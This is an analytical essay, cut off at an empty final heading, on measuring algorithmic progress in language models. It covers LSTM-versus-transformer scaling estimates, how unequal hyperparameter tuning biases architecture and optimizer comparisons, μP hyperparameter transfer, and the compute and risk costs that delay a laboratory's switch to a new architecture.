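Gundlach and colleagues report that an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much training compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, which the transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP. The ratio is 29 at a lower loss and about 77 at the training budgets of 2017. Only the 7.9 lies entirely within the measured range. According to the published fits, an LSTM would need about 10^18 FLOP to reach the loss where the ratio is 29, roughly ten times what the largest LSTM in the study used.

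They also measured what individual components contribute. Starting from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they reverted one component at a time and recorded how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

- Normalizing the numbers before each sublayer rather than after it gave a gain of 1.87.
- The AdamW optimizer gave a gain of 1.67 over plain gradient descent with momentum.
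- Rotary position encoding, which marks a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors, gave 1.44 over the method of 2017.
- A newer activation function, SwiGLU, gave 1.17.
- The choice of learning-rate schedule changed the result by less than 5%.

These gains do not multiply when the changes are combined. Multiplying the individual gains from the four changes that distinguish the modern transformer from the 2017-style one gives 3.55, but the researchers measured a combined gain of 1.33 from fitted curves and 2.7 from individual training runs. The gap between those two measurements shows how rough such numbers are. The researchers compare the ablations to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in its own car because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

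The components also barely changed the slope. The two transformers have exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, and switching optimizers made little difference either. If the gap between the exponents is real, then by the formula it would double the gain over seven orders of magnitude of scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gap as negligible and count all these improvements as independent of scale.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the compute frontier of 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 since the LSTMs of 2012. It is the product of three factors:

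- The change from LSTM to transformer accounts for 352, or 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale.
- Dividing compute between model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues advised in 2022, instead of as Kaplan and colleagues had in 2020, accounts for 3.7.
- The improvements that do not depend on scale account for 2.6.

The second factor is a change in the training recipe, and its effect also grows with scale. Kaplan and colleagues' rule increased the number of parameters as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27, so larger budgets produced models that were increasingly oversized for their data. By the study's formula, this mistake wasted about 20% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP, but reduced compute efficiency by a factor of 18 at 10^24 FLOP. The mistake may have lasted two years partly because its effect was small at the budgets researchers had available to look for it.

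### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest number depends most on extrapolating curves far beyond the data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter from a research organization that tracks trends in AI, points out that the study used runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to infer gains at budgets as high as 10^23 FLOP. The slopes might change over that range.

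The distance is even greater for the LSTM. The published fits reproduce the 2023 total only if 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is the transformer's budget. A matching LSTM would then need 3,360 times as much, or about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the study. If we instead give the LSTM the budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, as in the definition of f(C), the product of the first two factors falls from about 1,300 to about 230, and the total falls from 3,360 to roughly 600. Both versions are valid, but readers can't tell from the headline figure alone which model was given that budget.

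The total is also sensitive to the gap between the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap 25% larger or smaller but kept the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they left the coefficients unchanged instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but that test also changes the losses they had measured. The statistical error in the exponents is much smaller than 25%, at most 0.001 either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the slopes measured on small models with these settings would hold for large ones. The abstract of the version for ICML, a machine learning conference, gave a different total for the same period, 6,930.

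In the experiment's largest LSTM, with a width of 384, 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters were in the table that stores one vector for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The recurrent part that makes it an LSTM was only about 6% of the model. In the largest transformer, the table held less than half of the parameters. When the table makes up so much of a model, it can distort the measured slope of the scaling curve. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces much of the disagreement between the scaling laws of Kaplan and of Hoffmann to this kind of table, which Kaplan and colleagues left out of their parameter counts while working with small models. In a large LSTM, the recurrent part would hold most of the parameters, and the LSTM's curve could then be steeper or flatter than the one measured here.

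The LSTM also had only one layer. The researchers tested a two-layer version and found it worse at every size they tried, with a lower exponent. That result justifies using one layer at small sizes, but the successful LSTM translators of 2014 had four. At 10^22 FLOP, a one-layer LSTM with the study's ratio of tokens to parameters would be about 27,000 numbers wide, and probably nobody would build it.

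The baseline may also be undertuned. Gundlach and colleagues took most of the LSTM's settings from a 2017 study by Melis and colleagues, and searched systematically only for the best learning rate. They did check dropout, which made a small LSTM worse (a loss of 6.5, against 5.9 without it). They acknowledge that better settings could shrink the gap or change the slopes, and that they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. The transformer has had years of such work. The next section covers how much tuning can shift a comparison.

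The 128-token pieces of text may understate the transformer's advantage, because they leave little room for its main strength, the ability to use long context. Kaplan and colleagues used contexts eight times as long, and most of the transformer's lead came from the later tokens, so the gap in slopes might be larger with longer texts. On the other hand, the LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens at a time, which may have kept it from learning to use even the short context it had.

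Changing the assumed floor from 1.9 to anything between 1.6 and 2.2 has relatively little effect on the total. But according to the fits, no LSTM in the study got below a loss of about 4.8, so the experiment provides little evidence about how LSTMs behave near the floor. If their fixed-size state stops them from getting close to it, their loss curve will flatten out, and beyond some point no budget would let an LSTM match a transformer. The gain would then be infinite, and the extrapolation would be too low.

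The direction of the result seems fairly secure, since two studies with different context lengths both found that the transformer makes better use of scale. The size of the effect is uncertain, because these experiments are compatible with a total anywhere from several hundred to a few tens of thousands, and even that range assumes that both curves stay straight.

### Evidence for equal exponents

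Earlier work suggested that better architectures leave the slope of the learning curve unchanged. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) fitted learning curves in several domains, including language and images. Within each domain, better architectures and optimizers lowered the curve but did not make it steeper. In translation, Bansal and colleagues (2022) replaced the output half of a transformer with an LSTM and found almost the same exponent.

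If this held generally, small experiments would be enough to compare architectures. A gain of 2 in a small run would still be 2 in a large one, and a new architecture that did worse at a small size would never catch up.

Part of the conflict may arise because both of these studies varied the amount of training data, while Gundlach and colleagues varied compute, which depends on both data and parameters. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the compute exponent is pq/(p + q), where p describes how loss falls with more parameters and q how it falls with more data. If two architectures both have q = 0.28, but one has p = 0.34 and the other has p = 0.20, their compute exponents are about 0.154 and 0.117. Their curves would look equally steep in a study that varied data, but clearly different in one that varied compute. Kaplan and colleagues' finding that larger LSTMs make poor use of distant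 text fits this explanation, but nobody seems to have tested it directly on LSTMs and transformers.

The range of designs compared may also matter. Hestness and colleagues' language models were all recurrent networks, and Bansal and colleagues' LSTM still used a transformer's encoding of the source sentence. Neither study compared a pure LSTM with a pure transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also found nearly equal slopes between close relatives, two versions of the transformer. The results agree if most changes shift the curve without changing its slope, and only a few, such as replacing recurrence with attention, change the slope.

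Exponents from different studies can't be compared, because each study uses its own data and tokenizer. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained an exponent of 0.154 for the transformer, while Gundlach and colleagues obtained 0.093. This difference is more than twice the gap between the transformer and the LSTM. To show that one design scales better than another, researchers therefore have to train both on the same text.

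We know even less about scores on tests of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one capability scale, assumes that progress shifts the line relating capability to compute without changing its slope. It notes that the slope might change instead, in which case the gain could be substantially larger at larger compute budgets. Checking this would take measurements at very different budgets, which the paper leaves for future work.

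### Other designs that may gain with scale

Other architectures' advantages may also depend on scale, as the transformer's does. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) divides improvements into compute-dependent ones, whose benefits appear mainly in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any size. It classifies the transformer, mixtures of experts and sparse attention as compute-dependent, and rotary position encoding and layer normalization as compute-independent.

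They estimate the transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold, from the translation results that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. This is lower than the 77-fold figure from Gundlach and colleagues, but it still overstates the transformer's gain because the comparison was with ensembles of convolutional networks. An ensemble trains several networks and averages their outputs, which multiplies the compute for a modest improvement. The estimate is therefore not independent confirmation of a gain of roughly the size that Gundlach and colleagues found.

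Sanderson and colleagues then tested some of the improvements on small language models of two sizes. Multi-query attention, in the table below, saves memory when the model generates text by sharing one set of keys and values across the parallel attention operations in a layer.

| Improvement | Classified as | Gain with about 50 million parameters | Gain with about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
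| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |

The gains in the first two rows rise with size, as the classification predicts, though neither reaches 1. The last two rows fit less well, because a compute-independent improvement should give about the same gain at both sizes, but these gains fell, as if the curves were converging. Under the formula, the curves converge when the new design has the smaller exponent.

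None of these trends is firm, because the experiments used only two model sizes and a fixed 50,000 training steps. The reported gains are also inconsistent with the losses. In the larger model, both compute-dependent methods reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 for sparse attention and 3.535 for multi-query attention, against 3.542). By the paper's definition, both gains should be at least 1, but the paper lists both as below 1. The distinction between the two groups is useful, but these experiments only weakly support how the paper sorts particular methods.

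Mixtures of experts are a more important case because they have become so common. Gundlach and colleagues did not test them, but assumed from the literature a constant gain of at most 2. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from the research organization Forethought, argues that this is too low and that the gain is not constant. It cites one study that estimates a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20 at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. The two estimates differ widely on the size of the gain, since the higher one is for the smaller budget. But if the gain does grow with compute, it may have been too small at 2017 budgets to justify using mixtures of experts. That would help explain, along with communication costs and instability, the delay before they were widely adopted.

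### Progress relative to which baseline?

If gains depend on scale, the measured speed of progress depends on the baseline. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, gives an example. Suppose nobody improved the transformer between 2018 and 2025, but it was N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 training budgets and 10N times as efficient at 2025 budgets. Someone measuring progress against the LSTM would still record a tenfold improvement over those seven years, or almost 40% a year.

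If the new design's budget grows by a factor of r each year, its gain over the old design grows by a factor of r^(β/α − 1) each year. With α = 0.08, β = 0.10 and a budget that quadruples annually, the gain grows 41% a year even if neither design changes.

Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with their own estimates. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year, and compare the same models with two baselines. The models' compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate is zero. That rate would be somewhat above zero if mixtures of experts are themselves scale-dependent.

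Estimates of progress over a decade, such as Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023, may therefore combine gains from new algorithms with growing returns from an old one. If most of the measured progress came from scaling up the transformer, the trend depends on budgets continuing to grow, and forecasters can learn little from it about how often someone will find a better design.

Forethought tries to separate the two using figures from an earlier version of the study. With the budgets that developers actually used, the estimated gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold, so efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With every run held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain was 155-fold, and efficiency doubled about every 13 months. The latest version of the study would probably give a lower figure for growing budgets. Even the slower rate is mostly due to the transformer replacing the LSTM, without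 which the doubling time at a fixed budget would be far longer.

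## How much does tuning change the comparison?

The measured gap between two architectures depends partly on how much researchers tuned each one. An architecture leaves dozens of settings open, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of regularization (techniques that keep a network from fitting its training examples too closely). Tuning means training the model many times with different values and keeping the best ones, and few researchers have the resources to do this equally well for every design they compare.

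Unequal tuning can make a new architecture look better than it is, if the established one got less tuning, or make a good new design look worthless, if the new one got less. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, produced both errors with a single pair of networks: ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, and DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about as many parameters. They developed a training recipe for each network, both with the same batch size and 300 passes over ImageNet, and then trained both networks with both recipes.

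| ImageNet accuracy | Recipe developed for ResNet-50 | Recipe developed for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

ResNet-50 and DeiT-S each win when both are trained with that network's own recipe, so using one recipe for both favours the design it suits. When each network has its own recipe, DeiT-S leads by half a point. That is about five times the standard deviation between ResNet-50 runs that differ only in their random seed, so the lead is probably real, though small.

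### Equal designs, unequal tuning

Two equally good designs will appear to differ if one gets more trials. Suppose that for both designs, the final loss of a training run with randomly chosen settings is normally distributed, with a mean of 3.00 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A team tries 10 settings for the incumbent and 100 for its own design, and reports the best result for each.

If F(x) is the probability that one trial ends at or below a loss of x, then all n trials end above x with probability (1 − F(x))^n. This gives the distribution of the best loss, and the mean of that distribution is the expected best loss.

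| Trials | Expected best result, in standard deviations below the mean | Expected best loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.000 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.923 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.875 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.838 |

The team's design therefore appears better by 0.048. On the invented scaling curve from the first section, the incumbent would need 1.7 times as much compute to close that gap, so two identical designs show a compute-equivalent gain of 1.7. Repeating the study would usually give the same winner, because each of the 110 trials is equally likely to be the best and one design has 100 of them. That design wins 91% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution.

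Unequal tuning can also hide a real improvement. If the challenger's loss is 0.025 lower at every setting, but it gets 10 trials and the incumbent gets 100, the same arithmetic gives the challenger an expected best loss of 2.898, which is worse than the incumbent's 2.875.

Experienced researchers start near good settings, which this example ignores. The example's normal distribution also implies that tuning can lower the loss without limit, which is impossible. The table therefore probably exaggerates the gains from very large searches. The difference it shows between a handful of trials and a hundred is more realistic.

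Giving both designs the same number of trials doesn't fully solve the problem, because some designs are more sensitive to their settings than others. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019) ran 50 random trials each for a simple statistical classifier (logistic regression) and a convolutional network on the task of sorting film reviews into five grades of opinion. The simple classifier had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, but the convolutional network did better with more. Researchers with small and large tuning budgets would therefore have reached opposite conclusions, even though both reported their results honestly.

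"Show Your Work" recommends reporting the expected best result as a curve against the number of trials. This requires no additional training, because researchers can estimate F, the distribution of scores across trials, from the trials they have already run. But none of fifty randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing included all the details that "Show Your Work" recommends. For most older comparisons, readers therefore can't tell how much of the gap came from tuning.

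### Incumbents that caught up after retuning

By 2017 several newer recurrent networks seemed to have overtaken the LSTM. One was the recurrent highway network, which performs several processing steps for each token. Another came from neural architecture search, in which a program tested thousands of candidate designs. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) retuned both of them and the LSTM with the same automatic search over the learning rate, several kinds of dropout and a few other settings.

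The table gives their results on the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Design | Published perplexity | Perplexity after retuning, with 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| Design from architecture search | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

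All three improved, but the LSTM improved most and moved from last place to first. Another group working at the same time got an LSTM down to 57.3. Melis and colleagues think the LSTM gained most likely because the inventors of the highway network had already tuned their design more thoroughly, which is hard to avoid when developing a new one. They could not rule out that their own setup favoured the LSTM.

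Their results on a second collection of text, Wikitext-2, show that settings can carry over poorly even when the design stays the same. A one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 with the settings that were best for the Penn Treebank, and 65.9 after a new search. The new search put it in a tie for first among the three designs, when it would otherwise have finished last. This is a reason for caution about the LSTM baseline in the previous section, because Gundlach and colleagues took most of its settings from this study.

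Equal tuning took a lot of compute. The search needed about 1,500 trials to find the best settings for one four-layer LSTM. *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015) had already described separate random searches for the standard LSTM and each of eight variants. But the method was practical only because the models were tiny.

In computer vision, the incumbent had been undertuned for longer. Wightman and colleagues raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 architecture, from 75.3% with the original training recipe to 80.4%, leaving the architecture almost unchanged. Under an older recipe, tripling the network's depth to 152 layers had added only about two points. The best recipe trained for 600 passes over the data instead of 90, so part of the gain came from more compute. But a shorter recipe, with 100 passes over smaller images, still reached 78.1% using a little over half of the original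 compute, judging by the number of pixels processed.

The improved recipe changes how to read the vision transformer's early victories, many of which were over residual networks trained the old way. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, tried to separate the two causes. They started with a ResNet-50 at 76.1% and trained it with a recipe close to those used for vision transformers, which raised it to 78.8%. They then copied design features from the Swin transformer, a vision transformer that restricts attention to small windows, but kept convolutions in place of attention:

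- More layers in the middle of the network raised accuracy to 79.4%.
- Cutting the image into patches at the start made little difference (79.5%).
- A cheaper type of convolution in a wider network brought it to 80.5%.
- Larger kernels and a rearranged block had almost no net effect (80.6%).
- Using fewer activation functions and fewer normalization layers brought it to 81.4%, slightly above the Swin transformer of similar size.

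The recipe thus accounts for about half of the 5.3-point improvement, and none of the rest required attention. The recipe's share may be larger, because Wightman and colleagues' 300-pass recipe brought ResNet-50 to 79.8%, one point more than the borrowed recipe did. If the finished network, ConvNeXt, would not have benefited as much from a better recipe, tuning would explain about 70% of the improvement.

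ConvNeXt later had the opposite problem. *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022) trained several networks with one modern recipe, and only ConvNeXt did substantially worse with it, so the paper went back to ConvNeXt's original recipe. Keeping the shared recipe would have understated how well ConvNeXt performs.

The remaining argument for vision transformers was that they make better use of very large datasets. Smith, Brock and colleagues tested this in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) with NFNets, a family of convolutional networks published at about the same time as the first vision transformers. They trained the networks on about 4 billion labelled images, tuning the learning rate and the length of training but not changing the design. Their largest network reached 90.3% on ImageNet after roughly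 110,000 hours on one core of a Google chip. They estimate that a vision transformer that scored 90.2% would have taken 120,000 hours on the same chip.

The comparison is imperfect because the transformers' scores come from earlier papers, which used a slightly different dataset, and because NFNets run less well on other chips. Even so, it weakens part of the previous section's explanation of why vision transformers overtook residual networks. If another convolutional design of the same period keeps up with vision transformers when trained on billions of images, the built-in assumptions of convolution are probably less of a handicap at scale than the comparison with residual networks suggested.

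### Challengers tested with the incumbent's settings

People who propose a new design usually tune it more than its rivals, which biases the comparison in its favor. When researchers later test many proposals at once, they usually apply the incumbent's settings to all of them, which favors the incumbent.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer on a model with 223 million parameters. They kept the training settings the same for nearly all of them. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. The exceptions were mainly small changes, such as a better activation function, or designs that used more parameters or more computation. Several of the successful designs, including mixtures of experts, originated in the same software the researchers used,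 so its settings may already have suited them.

The researchers tested the effect of tuning on only one architecture, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Partway through training, it had a loss of 2.40, against 2.182 for the ordinary transformer. They tried 25 other configurations, and only two improved on the first result. The best reached 2.265, which closed about 60% of the gap, partly because it changed the design itself by using 2 repetitions instead of 16 and a slightly larger model.

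Narang and colleagues defend their fixed settings by arguing that a truly useful change should work without delicate tuning, and that if tuning were the main obstacle, a few more of the changes would have happened to suit those settings. These arguments are reasonable for small changes that a developer wants to drop into an existing model, but weaker for a new architecture. DeiT-S, for example, is useful even though it needed a different recipe from ResNet-50 to show its advantage.

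A recent repeat of the study reached a similar result with larger models. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 changes on a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 23 billion tokens, and measured average accuracy on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The baseline scored 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points across three runs with different seeds.

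Six changes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, but only two remained significant after correcting for 19 comparisons, some of which would look good by chance. The better of the two, Softpick, scored 49.2%. It sets attention weights below the average to exactly zero. The other, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds. Five changes made the model significantly worse.

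These failures are hard to interpret because Zhao and colleagues did not tune any of the changes individually. One of the worst, a new kind of residual connection from the team behind the Kimi models, raised the loss by 13%. That team is unlikely to have recommended a change that does this much damage under good conditions, so the shared settings or the reimplementation probably didn't suit it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned recipe might stabilize the three changes that failed at the larger size.

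Proposers' own results therefore tend to overstate the value of a new design, while tests that use the incumbent's settings tend to understate it. The true value will often lie between the two, and only tuning each design separately can narrow the range.

### What equal tuning did to claims about optimizers

The best recent example of separate tuning concerns optimizers, which are part of the training recipe but pose the same statistical problem as architectures. Most language models use AdamW, and many papers have claimed that alternatives train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten of these alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

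They tuned every optimizer by changing one setting at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeating until nothing helped. They did this in full for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For six more, they searched only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale. They then fitted a formula to these 12 results to predict the best settings at 1.2 billion parameters. A full search for AdamW at that size found settings that lowered the loss by less than 0.003 compared with the formula's.

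The main problem was the baseline, because many earlier papers had copied AdamW's learning rate from the published recipe for GPT-3. On a model with 100 million parameters, correcting the learning rate nearly doubled AdamW's speed, measured by the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss. That improvement was as large as the gains claimed for most alternative optimizers. Against a tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only 1.1 times as fast. At that size, the small gain in loss no longer improved scores on other tests.

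Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair. Weight decay, for example, controls how strongly training pulls the parameters towards zero. AdamW worked best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while Lion, a similar optimizer, needed about 0.6. Doubling the learning rate from its best value eliminated one optimizer's lead over another.

Even a carefully tuned comparison can mislead if another part of the training setup is faulty. The developers of the optimizer Sophia tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best rate for AdamW much lower than usual. With properly shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia in models below half a billion parameters.

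It is clearer that the alternatives' gains shrink than how the alternatives rank. A similar benchmark by a second team at about the same time ranked them differently, which Wen and colleagues attribute mostly to its smaller batches. Wen and colleagues also tested no models above 1.2 billion parameters. Their fitted curves predict that Muon, one of the best alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion, yet the developer of Kimi K2 chose a variant of Muon for that far larger model.

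Zhao and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 0.0003, less than a tenth of the 0.004 to 0.008 that Wen and colleagues found best at about half a billion parameters. Larger models generally need lower rates, and the two studies differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that Zhao and colleagues' incumbent may also have been undertuned.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

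Developers can't afford to run 1,500 trials of a model that costs millions of dollars to train, so they tune a small model and try to carry its settings over to the large one, a practice called hyperparameter transfer. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes an optimistic shortcut, which is to assume that the best settings for both models differ from the software's default values by the same factor. This often fails because the defaults don't account for how training changes with model size.

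The main difficulty is the width of the network. A unit in a hidden layer adds up d inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The Adam optimizer changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the error. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so one training step changes the unit's output in proportion to η·d. A learning rate that works at one width is therefore too high for a much wider network.

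The maximal update parametrization, or μP, corrects for this. It sets the hidden layers' learning rate to a base rate divided by d and draws their initial weights with variance 1/d. The size of each update relative to the existing weights then stays about the same at every width, and so does the best base rate. According to *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025), Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived μP in 2021, and Yang and colleagues turned it into a method for transferring settings in 2022.

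Suppose the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.008. At width 4,096, which is 16 times as wide, μP would give the hidden layers a rate of 0.0005. The small model's hidden layers have 1/256 as many parameters, so training it on the same number of tokens takes about 1/256 of the compute. A search with 100 trials would then use about 40% of the compute of one large training run, while the same search at the larger width would take 100 large runs.

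Researchers have confirmed that this works for pure transformers with up to 6.7 billion parameters and have studied it up to 10 billion, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026). A simpler option may be to keep the ordinary method and change only the learning rate of the layer that turns tokens into vectors. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that this nearly matches the quality of transfer under μP. Another common approach is to fit a formula to small runs, as Wen and colleagues did, which needs no theory but adds the cost of those runs.

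Transfer is less reliable for settings other than the learning rate, and for changes other than width. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) applied μP to networks for particle physics and found that the strength of regularization generally doesn't transfer. The length of training matters too. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the benefit of μP appears mostly early in training and lasts longer only if developers also adjust the weight decay. Smith and colleagues saw a related effect in NFNets, whose best learning rate fell as training got longer. The change was so regular that two trials were usually enough to find a good value.

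For a new architecture, the greater obstacle is that someone must first work out the scaling rules. These depend on how signals pass through each type of layer, so the transformer's rules don't automatically apply to other architectures. In *GQA-μP*, Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) give what they believe is the first derivation of the rules for grouped-query attention, a milder form of multi-query attention. Developers had by then used grouped-query attention in leading models for about three years. Research on the rules for hybrids of attention and state-space layers was still appearing in October 2026. A new architecture can therefore spend its first years without the kind of rules that let developers tune the transformer with little compute.

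### How much survives, and how long tuning takes

Few studies tune the new method and the incumbent separately, so any count of the gains that survive tuning is rough. Neither of the two recurrent challengers kept its lead over the LSTM. The best optimizers kept a 1.4-fold gain in small models, about half of a claimed doubling on a logarithmic scale, and a 1.1-fold gain in larger ones, about a seventh. The small vision transformer kept a half-point lead over ResNet-50, and larger ones roughly tied with a stronger convolutional design. Only one of Zhao and colleagues' 19 changes, run with the incumbent's settings, showed a significant gain at 1.2 billion parameters and also trained stably at 3 billion, but others might have done so with separate tuning.

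This sample may be too pessimistic, since researchers are more likely to re-examine claims they doubt, but it still gives a useful threshold. Tuning one setting of a weak baseline can halve the compute it needs, so a claimed gain of less than a factor of two means little unless the researchers show how they tuned the baseline. The 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the transformer over the LSTM is harder to explain by poor tuning.

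The time needed depends on what tuning includes. Searching for the best values of known settings takes days or weeks if enough chips are available, and hyperparameter transfer greatly reduces the compute required. Developing new training techniques takes years. An LSTM with 24 million parameters had a perplexity of 78.4 on the Penn Treebank in 2014 and 58.3 in 2017, two decades after the invention of the LSTM. ResNet-50 was still gaining several points of accuracy six years after its publication. A search in 2015 could not have found its later training recipe, because it relied on ways of altering and mixing training images that researchers had not yet invented.

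A new architecture can often reuse training techniques from the one it is meant to replace. The vision transformer did, and within months of its publication the DeiT training recipe brought it to 81.8% accuracy on ImageNet without extra data.

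## How do training costs delay a switch, and would they delay the next one less?

Besides tuning a new architecture, a developer must test it in larger and larger runs, rewrite software, and repeat the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Finally, the developer must risk a flagship run, the expensive run that produces its main model, on the new design. The expense and risk give developers a reason to wait, so a design can be better than the one in use for years before a leading laboratory adopts it.

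The next switch could be quicker, because the leading laboratories now have enough chips to test a promising design at large scale almost immediately. This should shorten the delay a lot for a design with a very large advantage. A design with a modest advantage would still be delayed, because its main obstacle is a lack of proof that it is better.

### What a developer pays

A developer normally tries a new architecture on a small model first and then on larger ones, since its advantage can change with size. If each trial run uses ten times as much compute as the one before, and the largest uses a tenth as much as the flagship run, the whole series uses about 11% of the flagship's compute. Training the existing architecture at the same sizes for comparison doubles this to 22%. Retuning hyperparameters adds more runs, though these need less compute once someone has worked out how to transfer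 hyperparameters from small models to large ones for the new design.

Laboratories can afford these trials. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of released models. At two smaller Chinese developers, over twelve-month periods ending in 2025, the share was 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax) and 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai). The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If we treat each company's final runs as one flagship training run, a series of trials for one new architecture would take between 2% and 5% of the company's research compute budget. The estimates have wide error margins, but they suggest that a laboratory can test a few new architectures a year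 without giving up much else.

More recent budgets are far larger. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the 2026 amount went to training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models. If final runs took the same share of this R&D spending as at the three companies above, they cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in those six months. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

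Software costs less money but requires engineers, who are scarce. Each operation in a network needs a kernel, a small program that carries it out on a particular chip. A new layer that does less arithmetic than attention can still run more slowly if its kernels are inefficient. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD, so a new kind of layer would need good kernels for several of these. The software that serves customers would also have to change. For a transformer, it manages a store of keys and values that grows as a conversation gets longer, while a linear-attention layer keeps a fixed-size state.

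The developer must then repeat post-training, the stage after the main run in which the model learns from human demonstrations, human ratings and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Settings that worked for the old architecture may not work for the new one. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate a great deal of text, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in the main run but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. An architecture with immature generation software would do badly at this stage, although one that generates text more efficiently could eventually have an advantage.

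The largest risk is a failed flagship run, mainly because of the lost time. Epoch AI found that training runs for leading language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027. A developer whose run failed after nine months would still be selling its previous model while competitors released new ones.

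Repeating a failed run also takes up chips that could serve customers. Anthropic reports that its customers want more compute than it has, so a repeat could mean turning away business. By Tom's Hardware's figures, the company had $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion serving customers, or nearly $7 of revenue for every dollar of serving costs. Additional customers might bring in less than this average, but the lost revenue could still exceed the price of the chips.

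### Why modest improvements wait for proof

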